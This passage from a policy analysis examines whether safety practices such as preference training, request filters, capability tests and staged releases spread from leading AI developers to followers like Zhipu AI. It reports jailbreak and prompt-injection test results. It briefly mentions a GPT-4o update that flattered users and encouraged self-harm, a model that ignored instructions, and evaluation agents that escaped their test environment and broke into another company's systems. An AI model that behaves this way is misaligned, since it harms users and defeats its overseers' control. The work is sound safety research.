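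A leading developer could settle whether safe behaviour passes from teacher to student by using two equally skilled versions of its best model, one with its usual safety training and one without. Both would work through the same several billion tokens of harmless programming and research tasks. The developer would then train copies of two large base models, the teachers' own and an open-weight one from another company, on each teacher's work, updating all the weights. Other students would also see the safety-trained teacher's refusals, and a control group of models would learn from their own successful answers. All the students would go through the same reinforcement learning. People and automated judges would then test their refusals, their choices when a goal conflicts with someone's safety, and their conduct on tasks that take hours.

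If the outside company's base model learned to refuse only when it saw refusals, Anthropic's warning would be right about refusals. If the careful teacher's students also took fewer harmful actions than other students after reinforcement learning, followers would be copying some safety along with capability. If that difference disappeared, a follower's model would be about as safe as its later training made it, whichever teacher it had learned from.

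## Whether safety methods spread between developers

A student model may pick up some of its teacher's caution by accident, but a developer that wants a safe model mostly has to do the safety work itself, often with methods another company invented. The best-known safety method that also makes a model more useful reached most large developers within two years of its first commercial success. Methods that only prevent harm spread less reliably and often in a weaker form, and several stop working once people can download the model.

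A rival can easily adopt a safety method if it is published, needs little unwritten know-how and pays for itself. The table gives rough ratings of the main methods on these three points.

| Method | Published? | Unwritten know-how needed | Does it pay the adopter? | Does it work on a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | yes | some | yes, users like the answers better | yes, until someone retrains the model |
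| Removing dangerous material from training data | yes | some | no | yes |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | partly | a lot, especially in biology | sometimes, as advertising | only useful before release |
| Filtering requests and answers | partly | some | rarely | no |
| Watching accounts for misuse | little | a lot | rarely | no |
| Releasing a model in stages | yes | little | no | only until the weights are out |

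### Training on human preferences

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues). They wanted a way to give a machine a goal that nobody could write as a formula. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices.

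With a language model, people compare two answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write answers with high scores.

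OpenAI tried reinforcement learning from human feedback on language models in 2019, but the method's commercial value became obvious only with InstructGPT in January 2022. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic published its own version of the method in April 2022, and DeepMind followed that September with a chatbot called Sparrow. Meta used the method for Llama 2 in July 2023, and Alibaba used it for Qwen that September. By January 2024, DeepSeek was using a simpler variant, invented at Stanford, that needs no separate reward model.

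DeepMind and Anthropic adopted the method fastest, and neither relied on papers alone. DeepMind had helped invent it, and some of Anthropic's founders had worked on it at OpenAI. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek took 18 to 24 months to adopt it.

A developer can copy preference training without copying its purpose, because the same training can reward caution, obedience or flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The spread of preference training is therefore only weak evidence that safety spreads between developers, though it is good evidence that useful techniques do.

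### Filters and dangerous-capability tests

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described a filter for requests and answers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) from 86% to 4.4%, but it also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and made the model about 24% more expensive to run. That is a large increase for a company that competes on price, as many Chinese developers do.

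Chinese companies already know how to build filters. Since August 2023 China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to keep out banned content, including political content. They could use similar software to block requests for help with weapons, so cost and priorities are probably bigger obstacles than missing know-how.

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Some also measure a skill that customers want. Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, reported no hacking results when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to CAISI. Two months later it published several hacking scores for GLM-5.3. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Zhipu AI probably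 published these scores at least partly because high ones impress security companies. Showing that a model could help make a virus brings no such publicity, and testing for this also requires specialists whom few AI companies employ.

### What an open release leaves behind

A developer that runs its own model can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version, but it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but not gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. People who have a model's weights can also remove its trained refusals.

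Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data may be more durable, because the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons, but an attempt with gpt-oss did not work. Filtering also seems to do little for simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Hacking is a difficult case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

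Data filtering also has to happen before pretraining is over, so a company that builds on someone else's base model can't use it. Even a company that does its own pretraining may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long run. Casper and colleagues want developers to be open about their methods and tests as well as their weights, so that others can avoid repeating such mistakes.

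Open weights also let outsiders make a model safer. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of R1 called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats (Ticong, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). People who use the original R1 do not get this protection.

### How followers' models perform in safety tests

Chinese models have become better at refusing openly malicious requests. In September 2025 NIST, which houses CAISI, reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 malicious requests about hacking, and it refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The tests covered different companies' models and may have used different requests,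 so they can't show how quickly any one developer improved.

GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in an email or document it reads. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. CAISI then used software to design attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open models but fewer than the American closed ones.

But GLM-5.2's caution had large gaps. It refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop an attack step by step without openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. Both models seem to have learned to recognise malicious requests better than dangerous tasks.

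In its comparison of safeguards, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights but tested the American models as the public gets them, with their filters switched on. This is the right comparison for judging what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can do, but it doesn't show how much protection Zhipu AI provides when it runs the model itself.

Followers also differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports tests by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing. MiniMax M2 and Claude resisted every jailbreak, DeepSeek's model resisted 87%, and Kimi K2 resisted 42%. Two Alibaba models of about the same size scored 84% and 32%. These results suggest that a follower can train a model to resist familiar jailbreaks if it chooses to, though one vendor's test can't establish that MiniMax M2 is as safe as Claude.

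The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, also found high risks in Chinese models but left most of the results anonymous, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Customers can't use anonymous results to choose a safer model, and developers have less to lose from a bad result. The delay in developing tests was not long. Another Chinese group published its first safety tests in September 2023, and the institute followed in April 2024.

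### Zhipu AI delays a release

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Zhipu AI announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, and would use the time to test and strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview for similar reasons four months earlier. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying an open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

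According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Zhipu AI said it had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. The company also planned to reserve sensitive features for approved security partners. Only the refusal training is part of the weights that people download.

GLM-5.3's refusal training proved weak. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic designed the test and competes with GLM's developer, but CAISI had found similar gaps in GLM-5.2.

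The security company Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in its tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Leading developers have similar problems. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations escaped their test environment that summer and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

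Zhipu AI thus adopted a leader's practice quickly but in a much milder form. A two-week delay gives defenders little time to repair their software, whereas Anthropic still offered Mythos only to vetted organisations. Zhipu AI may have copied the practice only because GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough to need it. OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. The practice took more than seven years from then to reach a Chinese developer, but for most of that time Chinese models were too weak to make a delay seem necessary.

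### Published frameworks and results

A safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, so the idea spread among the leading developers within eight months.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that it has spread much less beyond them. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. It asks a panel of experts to grade developers, and published its latest results in July.

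| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D- | D+ | C- |
| Zhipu AI | D | D- | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F | F |
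| Mistral AI | not graded | F | F | F | F |

Zhipu AI and Alibaba score close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind on current harms, which affect ordinary users, but fail on risk assessment. This fits the idea that developers adopt the safety measures that customers and regulators notice. The low grades of the American company xAI and the French company Mistral AI suggest that nationality is not the main reason for the differences.

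Some of the poor grades may reflect a failure to publish safety work more than a failure to do it. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, and just nine had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately. The total presumably also includes many small or older models for which a full safety report would matter little, so the share for the most capable models would be more informative.

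Developers can also abandon a practice after adopting it. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest AI companies have weakened important safety commitments as their models have grown more powerful. Developers rarely lose capabilities, but they can drop a burdensome safeguard whenever a competitor does without one. Measuring the lag only up to the date of adoption would leave out these reversals.

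### Why adoption might speed up

Leading developers often publish their safety methods but keep their capability methods secret. Anthropic explained how its filter worked, for example, but OpenAI did not disclose how it trained o1. A company loses few customers if a rival's model becomes safer, and it benefits if the rival avoids an accident that would damage the whole industry. Followers therefore have less to rediscover in safety research than in capability research, but secrecy about training still makes it harder for outsiders to judge a model's risks.

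Customers may also encourage developers to adopt safety methods. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that many companies have built software that relies on the model to refuse blatantly harmful requests. A company that switched to a less careful model might have to add its own filters. This gives developers a commercial reason to train refusals, but only for familiar kinds of request. But the House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies choose Chinese open models for their cost, their near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them. The committee also thinks China promotes open release to make other countries dependent on its models. A developer with that aim would lose users by delaying its releases.

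Governments can make developers adopt safety measures that they would not adopt voluntarily. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the US government directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Restricted access thus spread from one leading developer to another within weeks.

State laws work more slowly but cover more developers. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York will require the same from January 2027, with reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Since August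 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they release the weights.

Some followers fall below the thresholds in these laws. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI puts Zhipu AI's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says that it has doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, Zhipu AI will pass the threshold in 2028. The EU presumes that a model carries serious risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than a third of that. Followers that get better at saving compute can stay below such a limit for longer, although the EU can also designate individual models as carrying serious risks. American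 states would also find it hard to punish a company that only posts weights online from Beijing.

A company can also comply on paper without making its models much safer, since publishing a framework takes far less work than following it. Cumming (2025) writes in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the Future of Life Institute's previous index found that companies' practices fell short of their public commitments. Independent audits could narrow that gap more than publishing another framework would.

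AI models may soon supply some of the skill that smaller developers lack. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery of users. The agents reduced the failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A smaller developer with few safety researchers might get similar help by renting a model, much as a newcomer could rent help with capabilities research.

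This help has limits. The agents worked on failures that someone had already defined and found a way to measure, and models are still poor at judging which safety research is worth doing. The agents also worked on small models, so their fixes might not last through the long reinforcement learning of a frontier model. Above all, a developer has to want the fixes, so cheap safety research would help a company that lacks experts more than one that sees no reason to spend money on safety.

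### Comparing the lags

Two safety methods have dates that allow a rough comparison with a capability that spread between the same companies.

| What spread | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences (safety and usefulness) | OpenAI, January 2022 | Meta, July 2023 | 18 months |
| A language model like GPT-3 (capability) | OpenAI, May 2020 | Meta, May 2022 | 23 months |
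| Holding back a model because of its hacking skills (safety) | Anthropic, April 2026 | Zhipu AI, August 2026 | 4 months |
| Building complete cyberattacks (capability) | Anthropic, April 2026 | Zhipu AI, August 2026 | 4–5 months |

In both pairs, the safety method spread at least as fast as the capability. But preference training spread partly because it improved the product, and Zhipu AI's two-week delay was a much weaker measure than Anthropic's restriction. The dates show only when a follower first did something similar, not when it matched the original in quality. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that capability is "more portable than control", but it offers a theory and no experiments.

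For public safety, the important period is the time a follower's model has a dangerous capability without equally good protection:

unprotected time = date the follower's safeguards match the leader's − date the follower reaches the capability

This period began on 14 August for GLM-5.3 and had not ended when Fasano and colleagues published their results on 29 September. It may never end for copies that have already been downloaded, because filters added later cannot reach them. A developer could make the period zero or negative by finishing its safeguards before release.

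Measuring this figure for every leading developer would require repeated tests with the same harmful requests and jailbreaks, plus some new ones that nobody could have trained against. Testers would have to examine both the developer's own service and the downloaded weights, then check a few months later whether the safeguards were still in place. CAISI already has a private set of requests and tests the American models with their filters on, but it would also need to test Zhipu AI's and Moonshot AI's own services. Safety methods would be catching up with capabilities if the unprotected time shrank from one generation of models to the next, but if it shrank only for openly malicious requests, followers would be copying the most visible part of safety.
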